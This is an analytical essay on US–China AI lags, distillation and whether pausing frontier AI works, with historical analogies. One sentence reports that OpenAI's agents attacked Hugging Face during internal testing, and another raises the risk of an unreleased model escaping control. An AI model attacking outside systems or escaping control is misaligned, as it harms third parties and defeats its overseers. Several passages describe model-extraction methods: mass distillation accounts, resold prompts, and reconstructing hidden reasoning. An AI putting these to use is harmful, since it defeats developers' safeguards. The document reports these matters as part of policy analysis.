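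Companies face a version of the same problem. Amodei justifies being at the frontier by arguing that rivals copy what a leading company does. The counterfactual argument holds only if rivals ignore what it does, at least when it slows down. Both can be true, because rivals may copy a popular safety practice that helps them recruit and still refuse to copy a delay that would hurt their business. But a company that makes both claims should explain why rivals would follow its other choices and not its decision to slow down. When Amodei called for pacing, the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed the call within days, which is some evidence of influence, although agreeing in public is much easier than slowing down.

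The belief can also create the behaviour it predicts. In the column of the table where a catastrophe is four times as bad as a win is good, each state would rather pause if the other does. But a state that puts the chance of its rival racing above about 37% expects to do better by racing (0.25 ÷ 0.675 ≈ 0.37). The rival sees this and has even more reason to race. Both could end up racing even though each would have paused if the other had, and each could then cite the other's racing as proof that it was right.

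Political language can push a state past that point. President Trump said that "who wins AI wins", which describes AI as a winner-takes-all contest, the assumption that leaves the least room for a pause. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China, and notes the large defence contracts that Palantir and Scale won in the same period. Governments have heard this story partly from people who profit from it, though that doesn't make it false.

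Bauschard describes a more dangerous way for the prediction to come true. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research division of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the lead became permanent. If the American government sped up AI development because it feared a hostile China, it could give China a reason to become more hostile.

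## How far rivals trail and how much they depend on the leader

Estimating how long a one-sided stop would delay frontier AI progress requires knowing how far ahead the leader is and how fast the follower would advance after the leader stops. Researchers have measured the lead many times, but their estimates of how far Chinese models trail range from about two to nine months. The follower's speed depends on how much Chinese companies learn from American ones, and the evidence on that is indirect.

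### How researchers measure a lag

Researchers usually measure how far a follower trails by counting the time between the leader's first model to reach a given score on a common index and the follower's first model to match it. Sebastian Raschka, a language-model researcher, has done this for open-weight models released since May 2024, according to a Japanese summary of his work, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1 and came out 64 days after it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, when Fable 5.1 was 93 days old.

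The lag had grown by a month although neither model had changed. A lag grows every day until a follower releases something better, then drops suddenly. Estimates made just after a big Chinese release therefore make Chinese companies look closer than they usually are. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

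Comparing release dates also tends to understate the lag, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models private for months, while ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once. The lag is four months by release date and seven by completion date. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimates for this reason, though that figure is its author's personal judgement. Completion dates matter more for decisions about pacing, but release dates are the better measure for someone worried about criminals, who can mostly use only released models.

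The measured gap between rivals can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. A project at SPAR, a research programme in AI safety, compared 447 models in March 2026 and found that the gap between the United States and China varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric. It also found that companies' own scores were about five percentage points higher than independent ones. The exaggeration was similar in both countries, so it should mostly cancel out in comparisons between them, but comparing one company's own score with an independent test of another's model can still be misleading.

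Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails depend heavily on the method. Its developer, Moonshot, claimed that it was comparable to the best American models. It scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude Fable 5 scored 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP. Raschka put its lag at 95 days. The American and British governments tested it on hacking and concluded that it was about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

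A small percentage difference in scores is a poor measure of how far behind a rival is in time. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap between the United States and China "effectively closed" because the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March, according to MeriTalk (2026). The five-point gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 on Epoch's scale is also about 3%, but that percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The lag depends on how long the frontier takes to rise five points.

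### The estimates

Epoch AI has made the most widely used estimate of how far rivals trail. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of its index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average, or about eight points on the index. An earlier version of this comparison gave three months and seven points.

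The four-month figure doesn't mean that Chinese companies have nearly halved their lag, because it covers only a few months of 2026, while the seven-month figure covers several years. Open-weight models and Chinese models also overlap only partly. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Raschka's list includes American ones from Meta and Amazon, and Chinese companies don't publish the weights of everything they build.

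The estimates most relevant to danger are about hacking. In July 2026 AISI judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, the tests covered separate tasks, such as finding security flaws and analysing encryption, and longer attacks that the models carried out on their own. These tests don't show how far the models trail in biology or AI research.

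| What was compared | Lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models on a general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| The same, allowing for unreleased American models | about 9 months | ChinaTalk |
| Best open-weight and closed models on a general index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models at release, on an early version of Artificial Analysis's index, 2024–2026 | 2 to 6 months | HeadTopics |
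| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | NDTV |
| Kimi K3 on hacking, 2026 | about 6 months | CFR |

The gap may have widened since. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that it could grow from three to six months to as many as nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models. It put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the current version of Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The same two models look much closer on the early version that Raschka uses, where they score 368 and 337. Artificial Analysis has since added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. Raschka's frozen version allows a fair comparison between years, but it measures fewer of the skills that now separate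 the best models.

Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in August 2026 that Chinese and open-weight models trailed the leader by about eight months and that AI's hacking ability was doubling about every five months. On those figures, the leader's models can handle hacking tasks about three times as long as the follower's can (2 to the power of 8/5 is about 3). But the short lag also means that abilities spread soon after they appear. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare.

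Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, objects to describing the US and China as competing over a single lead. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, he points out that some things are possible only with a Chinese model, such as running a highly capable system on your own computer without the developer's permission. A criminal might prefer a slightly weaker model that no one monitors. The lag is therefore a poor guide to some kinds of misuse, but when a wholly new ability first appears still depends on the most advanced models.

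### What followers gain from the leader

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people who want to slow American AI should ask what the gap would be if the United States did slow down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. ChinaTalk similarly writes the unaided gap as seven months plus X, where X is what China gains from American advances.

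Distillation is probably the largest part of X. A developer asks a stronger model many questions, records its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains another model to imitate them. Distillation has become more valuable because American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from what works. In early 2024 the share was about a twentieth, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can copy the resulting skills without repeating most of the trial and error.

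Besides distilling the leader's models, followers hire its researchers and rebuild its methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Several other laboratories released reasoning models soon after OpenAI released its first.

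#### The compute-based estimate

IFP has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies catch up, and both ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours describe the result. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about half, to 6.5 months. According to 80,000 Hours, distillation therefore helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

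These figures fit a simple rule:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

A compute ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for 3.25 months of the 13-month lead. Quadrupling Chinese compute would cut the ratio to 4 and the lead to 6.5 months, the same effect that distillation has in the estimate.

The calibration relies on scarce evidence, mainly experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its most powerful model, R1, into smaller ones. In one experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from R1 raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This is a large gain, but DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, and mathematics answers are easy to check. A Chinese company that distills Claude sees less of the reasoning and is training a much larger model, which already has many of the skills that the small one lacked. Interconnects'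 *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. They can be massive where a laboratory has no full training process of its own for a skill, but most distillation just uses a model to clean up existing data.

The lead that a compute advantage gives is also uncertain. In its August report, IFP estimated that the US had about a tenfold compute advantage and an actual lead of about eight months, and that countering distillation could add about seven more. That implies a lead of about 15 months without distillation, whereas the rule above gives only 11 for a tenfold advantage. IFP attributes the seven months to a US industry estimate, and American companies have an interest in a high figure. Scott Alexander's conversion, mentioned earlier, gives one to two years for the same advantage.

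The size of the compute gap depends on what is counted. IFP says American and allied producers make 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China, but Chinese companies have narrowed the gap in usable compute by buying, smuggling and renting American chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimated in April that China had compute equal to 2.5 to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. It warned that such totals mislead because some chips are much worse for training and the total is split among competing companies.

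IFP's remaining gap of 6.5 months matches the observed gap. But ChinaTalk thinks the true gap is about nine months once unreleased models are included, and that followers gain more than 6.5 months from the leader because they benefit from more than distillation. Together these imply an unaided gap of more than 15.5 months, so the compute advantage would have to account for more than the 13 months IFP estimates. ChinaTalk's summary nevertheless gives 13 to 14 months, which is a reasonable central guess but not precise enough to plan a pause to the month.

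Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The agreement among several people is some evidence for a doubling, but they are working from the same few experiments and may not have reached the figure independently.

#### What the companies report

Almost all of the best-known figures that American companies have published on the scale of distillation come from Anthropic. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the company's first detailed report, in which it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with Claude. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba alone had exchanged more than 151 million in three months.

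Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, a caveat SCSP stressed about an earlier set. They also measure how much data companies collected, which is a poor guide to how much their models improved. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 13 million to MiniMax, but this doesn't imply that MiniMax's models improved nearly 90 times as much.

The US government goes further than the US companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". China denies the accusation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American laboratories are treating as theft a technique the whole industry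 accepts. SCSP also believes the campaigns took place, but cautions that benchmark scores can't separate China's own engineering gains from those due to copying.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they have since made distillation much harder. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests the new measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. It has also begun charging for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, and the measures might reduce its revenue by about 5–7%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these claims are right, X may already be shrinking, and the next year of Chinese releases will be a useful test of how large it was.

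But the protection is partial, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around it. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved substantially when trained on these reconstructions.

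Hiding a model's reasoning does the least to prevent copying in programming. A developer using Claude to write software can see every file it edits and every test it runs, and a rival can train on that sequence of actions and check the code automatically. ChinaTalk thinks programming is where Chinese companies have copied most and are closest to the frontier. It is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so it is where a leader trying to pace recursive self-improvement would most need protection.

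#### Whether Chinese progress would continue without it

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese AI progress would not stop or slow substantially without American models. It accepts that training on those models' outputs, known as distillation, is a very efficient way to give a new model some basic reasoning ability, but denies that this is the main driver of Chinese progress. A distilled model still has to learn its other abilities through its developer's own training.

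Chinese companies also have strong reasons to get more out of each chip. Chan told a congressional committee in April that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese laboratories than at American ones, largely out of necessity. One of Moonshot's models, for example, stores its weights at very low numerical precision, which makes it much cheaper to run.

ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency closes the gap. It cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to discover better methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments. Efficient Chinese methods also spread to American companies, which can use them with more chips. This argument seems right about the lead, because a method that everybody adopts doesn't change who is ahead. It is less relevant to a stop, where the question is whether Chinese companies could keep advancing on their own.

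Distillation may also hold Chinese companies back. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he did so partly to avoid angering the White House, but that he also said copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to surpass the leader. If other Chinese companies follow him, or if American protections force them to, they might fall further behind at first and then depend less on the leader. In that case, during an American slowdown they would advance slowly for a few months and faster later.

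### Two ways for the United States to slow down

ChinaTalk considers two policies in light of how much rivals depend on the leader. One restricts what American companies put into AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. The other lets them keep building but makes them hold new models back longer for safety testing.

ChinaTalk concludes that restricting inputs would eliminate a sizable part of the US lead, but probably not all of it. The main reason is that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its lead. Under the rule derived from IFP's figures, halving American compute cuts the ratio from 16 to 8 and the compute-based lead from 13 months to 9.75. Cutting compute by three-quarters reduces the lead to 6.5 months.

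How much of that lead remains depends on how distillation's effect changes with the size of the lead, which IFP's estimate doesn't establish. If distillation always recovers half the compute-based lead, the actual gap would be 4.9 months after halving American compute and 3.25 months after quartering it. If distillation always recovers 6.5 months, the gap would be 3.25 months after halving and zero after quartering. On these figures, ChinaTalk's conclusion holds for a moderate restriction but not necessarily for a severe one.

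The calculation doesn't cover limits on automated research. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, as METR found at Anthropic, an American limit on automation would give up a growing advantage. Chinese companies are strongest in programming and could keep automating their research. ChinaTalk would reply that their programming ability comes largely from following American models, but the companies would keep whatever they had already learned.

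Delaying releases, by contrast, may hardly change the gap between the best models on each side. Suppose that drafting is worth about six months to Chinese companies and that American companies hold each model for an extra six months. The Americans release later, but the Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap would probably stay the same and might even widen. American companies would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to their Chinese rivals.

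ChinaTalk points out that this policy isn't pacing, because it doesn't slow the growth of capability inside the companies. It would reduce the chance of criminals using a new model before anyone had tested it, but not the chance of an unreleased model escaping control. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before release. A longer delay also gives spies more time to steal a model, and a single theft could cancel the delay's benefit. IFP believes AI companies can't currently prevent well-resourced states from stealing their weights.

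### How long a lead would last

If only the leader stops, the stop can delay the frontier by at most the lead divided by the follower's speed. The table applies this formula to leads of four months (Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models), seven months (its average for Chinese models), nine months (ChinaTalk's adjusted figure) and 13 months (IFP's estimate of the lead without distillation). A speed of 1 is the leader's pace before the stop, and the last two columns assume a one-year stop.

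| Lead | Longest hold-up at speed 1 | Longest hold-up at speed 0.5 | After a 12-month stop, speed 1 | After a 12-month stop, speed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | leader 8 months behind | leader 2 months behind |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | leader 5 months behind | leader 1 month ahead |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | leader 3 months behind | leader 3 months ahead |
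| 13 months | 13 months | 26 months | leader 1 month ahead | leader 7 months ahead |

Halving the follower's speed helps the leader as much as doubling its lead. But nobody has measured how fast a follower moves without a leader. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, so no past period shows how fast Chinese companies would move alone. The speed of 0.5 is an illustrative assumption, and the true figure could even be above 1.

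IFP's estimate allows a rough guess at the speed. If Chinese compute alone would put the country 13 months behind, and that compute keeps growing as before, Chinese companies could reach today's American frontier by themselves in about 13 months. They are now about 6.5 months behind, so they would cover the distance at half the leader's pace.

If the leader stopped development completely but left its existing models available, followers could keep distilling them and might catch up in about seven months. Only then would they have to work without a leader. The frontier would therefore be held up for about seven months and then advance more slowly for a period. Withholding the models would slow followers sooner, which is one reason to combine the two policies.

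The bottom-right cells of the table are probably too optimistic because they combine the longest lead with the lowest speed, which counts much of the same dependence twice. A lead of 13 months assumes that Chinese companies no longer benefit from distillation, so an American stop would slow them less and their speed would be closer to 1.

### How large a lead would be enough

According to Qian, better measurements wouldn't settle the argument about slowing down, because people never consider any lead large enough. Epoch AI's index has consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian attributes this partly to lasting shock at DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and partly to what she calls the "but China" bundle, other Chinese strengths that people treat as evidence about frontier AI.

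She examines several of these strengths and finds that most matter little during a pause:

- Chinese universities train many AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
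- China's large population produces a lot of data, but companies everywhere train their models mostly on the same, largely Western, internet. Progress also depends increasingly on specialised training data, which Chinese companies still buy from elsewhere.

Other worries concern how widely people use Chinese AI, especially open-weight models. China may well lead in use, but Qian argues that this is separate from frontier capability. People who combine these comparisons can always find one on which China seems to be winning. She fears that "get ahead first" will then become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

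Qian's argument explains why the debate continues, but it doesn't show that the present lead is long enough for a pause. Even if she is right about the psychology, someone who thinks China is only four months behind and would keep its speed has good reason to worry about a year-long stop. Most of the evidence she cites against the "but China" bundle also concerns the next year or so. Electricity could matter much more in a longer contest if China learns to make better chips.

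Under the hold-up formula, a leader that stops for P months without losing first place needs a lead of P months times the follower's speed during the stop, as a fraction of its current speed. A 12-month stop takes a 12-month lead if the follower keeps its pace and a six-month lead if it slows by half. Anyone who calls the current lead too small could make that claim precise by saying how long a pause they have in mind and how fast they expect China to move alone.

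IFP thinks tighter chip controls and measures against distillation could, in the best case, extend the American lead to more than two years. With such a lead, the United States could stop for a year and still be about a year ahead, even if Chinese companies didn't slow down. That remaining lead would be longer than most estimates of the current one.

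## What happened when other technologies were restricted

Governments and scientists have restricted other technologies, and in a few cases researchers have measured how much of the work moved elsewhere. The best measurements come from climate policy, which raises almost the same worry as AI. If Europe charges its factories for the carbon dioxide they emit, production might move to countries where emitting is free.

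### Measuring displacement

Economists call this carbon leakage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, defined the leakage rate this way:

leakage rate = rise in emissions elsewhere ÷ fall in emissions where the policy applies

The leakage rate measures displacement as the share of a policy's emissions cut that is offset by increases elsewhere. If a policy cuts European emissions by 100 tonnes and raises emissions elsewhere by 30, leakage is 30%, and global emissions fall by 70 tonnes. At 100%, global emissions don't change. The rate can also be negative if emissions elsewhere fall too, for example because a company develops cleaner methods for its European factories and then uses them everywhere.

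To estimate what would have happened without the policy, researchers usually compare the restricted group with a similar group that the policy didn't touch:

effect = change in the restricted group − change in the comparison group

Suppose output in the restricted places falls from 100 to 90 while output in similar unrestricted places rises from 100 to 120. Comparing the two changes gives an estimated effect of −30. But if 10 of the 120 moved there because of the restriction, both groups would otherwise have reached 110. The restriction then removed 20 units from the restricted places, and half of them reappeared in the unrestricted ones. The simple comparison counts the displaced output twice, so the more output a restriction displaces, the more the comparison exaggerates its effect.

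The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, limits the emissions of about 14,000 power stations and industrial sites and lets companies trade emission permits. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,122 multinationals that reported their emissions by region between 2007 and 2014. Of these, 261 owned sites covered by the system. Smaller sites are exempt, so the researchers could compare regulated multinationals with unregulated ones. Multinationals are a good place to look for leakage, the shift of emissions to countries with looser rules, because they already operate abroad and can move production more easily than other firms.

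Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no evidence that regulated companies had moved emissions out of Europe. They could rule out a leakage rate above 14%, meaning that a company added at most 14 tonnes elsewhere for every 100 it cut in Europe. Regulated companies also reduced their emissions outside Europe. The researchers attribute the result to modest differences in carbon prices between countries, so it may not hold for a much stricter policy. Their data also can't show whether foreign competitors took sales from European companies. In *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, a European Central Bank working paper, Böning, Di Nino and Folger concluded that some leakage did occur.

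Predictions had been more pessimistic. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies whose leakage estimates averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. Taken together, studies of actual outcomes found no significant effect on international trade or on emissions within firms, but they did find a significant effect on investment, with companies setting up more subsidiaries outside the regulated areas. Factories can run for decades, so displacement may begin when companies build their next factory elsewhere, and a study that covers only a few years could miss most of it.

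Leakage also depends on how easily others can supply the same thing. Electricity crosses American state lines easily, and one modelling study in the review put leakage from California's trading system at 45%. In China's regional pilot schemes, companies shifted emissions to unregulated sister firms even though the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne. The models also predict less leakage when more countries take part. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of global emissions covered lowered the predicted rate by almost five points. In one study, leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's effort.

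The analogy with AI is weak in one respect. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a climate policy with 14% leakage keeps most of its benefit. If a restriction on AI stopped six of every seven dangerous projects, the seventh could still build the system the restriction was meant to prevent. For AI, researchers would need to measure both the share of the work that moves elsewhere and how long the restriction delays the first dangerous system.

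### Embryonic stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. Federal grants could pay for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing), but not for creating or studying new ones. Companies, donors and state governments could still fund work on new lines.

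Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting the later papers that cited 16 of the field's founding papers, separately for authors in the United States and abroad. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. RNA interference was an equally exciting breakthrough from the same year, 1998, but no policy restricted it. If American scientists kept pace in RNA interference but fell behind in stem cells, the policy was probably the reason.

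American scientists did fall behind, producing 35–40% less than expected overall. American output was about 59% lower than foreign output in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower between 2004 and 2007, after allowing for the pattern in RNA interference. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The recovery came mainly from researchers who worked around the restrictions. Researchers at the top 25 American universities almost fully recovered after 2003, while those at other institutions did not. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors within two years, and kept this research physically separate from anything with federal money. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. State funding arrived too late to explain the start of the recovery.

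These results show how much American scientists lost relative to foreign ones, but not how much work moved abroad. American output was 41% behind on average from 2002 to 2007. Suppose the United States and the rest of the world would each have produced 100 papers without the policy. A 41% gap could mean that American scientists produced 59 papers and foreign ones still produced 100, so the field lost 41 papers. It could also mean that 26 papers moved abroad, making the totals 74 and 126, so the field lost none.

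In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues counted all 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. They compared each country's share of these papers with its share of papers in two unrestricted fields.

| Where the authors worked | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
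| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Over the whole period, American scientists kept at least as large a share of embryonic stem cell research as of the other fields, so Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because scientists published only 42 papers in the first five years, and an early American delay hardly affects the decade's total.

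The countries with restrictive rules, such as Germany, Japan and Italy, had less than half the share they had in comparable fields. Many of these countries made the research illegal, whereas the United States only withheld one source of funding. But shares add up to 100%, so a larger share for countries with flexible rules doesn't prove that they took over work the others gave up.

There is some direct evidence that they did. In interviews for a doctoral thesis that Vakili and colleagues cite, scientists in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave them a chance to make a mark in the field. Vakili and colleagues also cite a study that found that Americans lost ground in creating new cell lines, the work the policy targeted, while researchers in countries with flexible policies did more of it.

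As in AI, the restricted scientists were near the frontier and had capable colleagues abroad. But the American policy was a weak restriction, since private funding was roughly as large as public funding in the years after it. Withholding public money from AI would do even less, because private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI development. A legal limit on training would be more like the German rules. American stem cell researchers also mostly opposed the policy and worked hard to get around it, while more than 1,100 employees of AI companies have asked for help in slowing their own field.

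### The atomic bomb

Fear of a rival drove the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, and that fear turned out to be mistaken. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilárd, a physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried that Germany would build a bomb, and in August 1939 he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. The United States began building the bomb in earnest in 1942 and spent about $2 billion on it.

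Szilárd and his colleagues also restricted their own field by withholding results that could help Germany. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes an arrangement in which a journal checked a paper, recorded who made the discovery first, and withheld the details until later. Scientists could then keep their results secret without losing credit, which removed one of the main reasons to publish.

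Germany's programme turned out to be small. In 1942 German officials decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and the physicists worked mostly towards a reactor. They never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Late in 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little they had done. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around that time because its original purpose no longer applied, but almost everybody else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States tested a bomb in July, and in August it dropped two on Japan.

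The claim that Germany would build the bomb anyway was false for most of the project. Believing it was reasonable in 1939, since Germany had excellent physicists and nobody could inspect their laboratories. But learning the truth didn't stop the work, because by then the United States had a war with Japan to finish and a growing rivalry with the Soviet Union. Anyone who says they are building a dangerous technology only because of a rival should therefore be able to say what they would do if they learned that the rival was not building it.

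Germany held back from building an atomic bomb, and the United States built one anyway. Soviet spies inside the American project then passed on its designs, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American one. Historians commonly estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Rivals can similarly learn from AI companies' models or steal them, so a leading company that races because it fears a rival may speed up that rival.

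The main difference is that outsiders know much more about Chinese AI than the Allies knew about German physics. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone can test them to see what the companies can build. But the tests don't show what the Chinese government intends, and intentions were what the Allies got wrong about Germany.

#### The forecasts of many nuclear states

After the Second World War, people forecast that nuclear weapons would spread rapidly. In a 1960 election debate, John F. Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. In March 1963, as president, he said he was haunted by the possibility that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" could have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

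Five countries had tested a nuclear bomb by the end of 1964. By the end of the 1970s there were about seven nuclear-armed states, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, and India, which tested a device in 1974. There are nine now. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them.

A trend line would have done better than Kennedy at first. Four countries joined the United States in having nuclear weapons in the 19 years after 1945, or one about every five years. Extending that rate gives about eight nuclear states by the end of the 1970s, close to the real number. By 2026, the same rate gives 18, twice the real number. A forecaster who checked the line in 1979 would have had good reason to trust it, but it would have become steadily less accurate after that.

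Kennedy's figures are better understood as estimates of how many countries would be able to build a bomb. That number did grow, roughly as people feared. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan all explored building nuclear weapons but gave up the effort. Their reasons included American protection or pressure, the cost, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968. The forecast failed because it assumed that countries able to build the weapon would choose to.

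The warning may also have helped prevent the outcome it predicted, since fear of a world with 20 nuclear states was one reason governments negotiated the treaty. This makes alarming forecasts hard to grade, because when the predicted harm doesn't happen, we often can't tell whether the forecast was mistaken or prompted people to prevent the harm.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI has limits. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants that inspectors can find. A country that gave up the bomb could still have nuclear power, so it lost little economically. With most frontier AI systems, the dangerous technology is also the profitable one. Publishing an open-weight model also has no equivalent in nuclear weapons.

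### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes viruses more harmful or better at spreading, to learn which natural changes would be dangerous. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and their work became known in 2011. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year.

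In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later exempted roughly half. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of the riskiest proposals. By 2019 reviewers had cleared both Fouchier and Kawaoka to resume their work on bird flu.

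Nobody appears to have measured displacement in this case as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells, and doing so would be difficult. With only about 20 projects, a few extra experiments in another country would be a large shift but would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in the number of papers. The evidence is therefore a handful of facts about particular laboratories, which support different conclusions.

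The pause reached beyond American borders because the NIH also funded Fouchier's research. When one country funds much of the world's research in a field, its restrictions can directly slow work elsewhere. But other countries also had the skills to do this kind of research. In 2013, before the American pause, a team in Harbin, China, published experiments in which it combined bird flu with a human flu virus and produced hybrids that spread through the air between guinea pigs.

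The effect of the pause also depended on how it was defined. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover a project in which EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Critics have argued ever since that it should have. Work near the boundary of a restriction may continue under the same funder, without moving elsewhere, because someone decides that the rule does not cover it. AI companies have the same freedom when they decide whether their own models have crossed a danger threshold.

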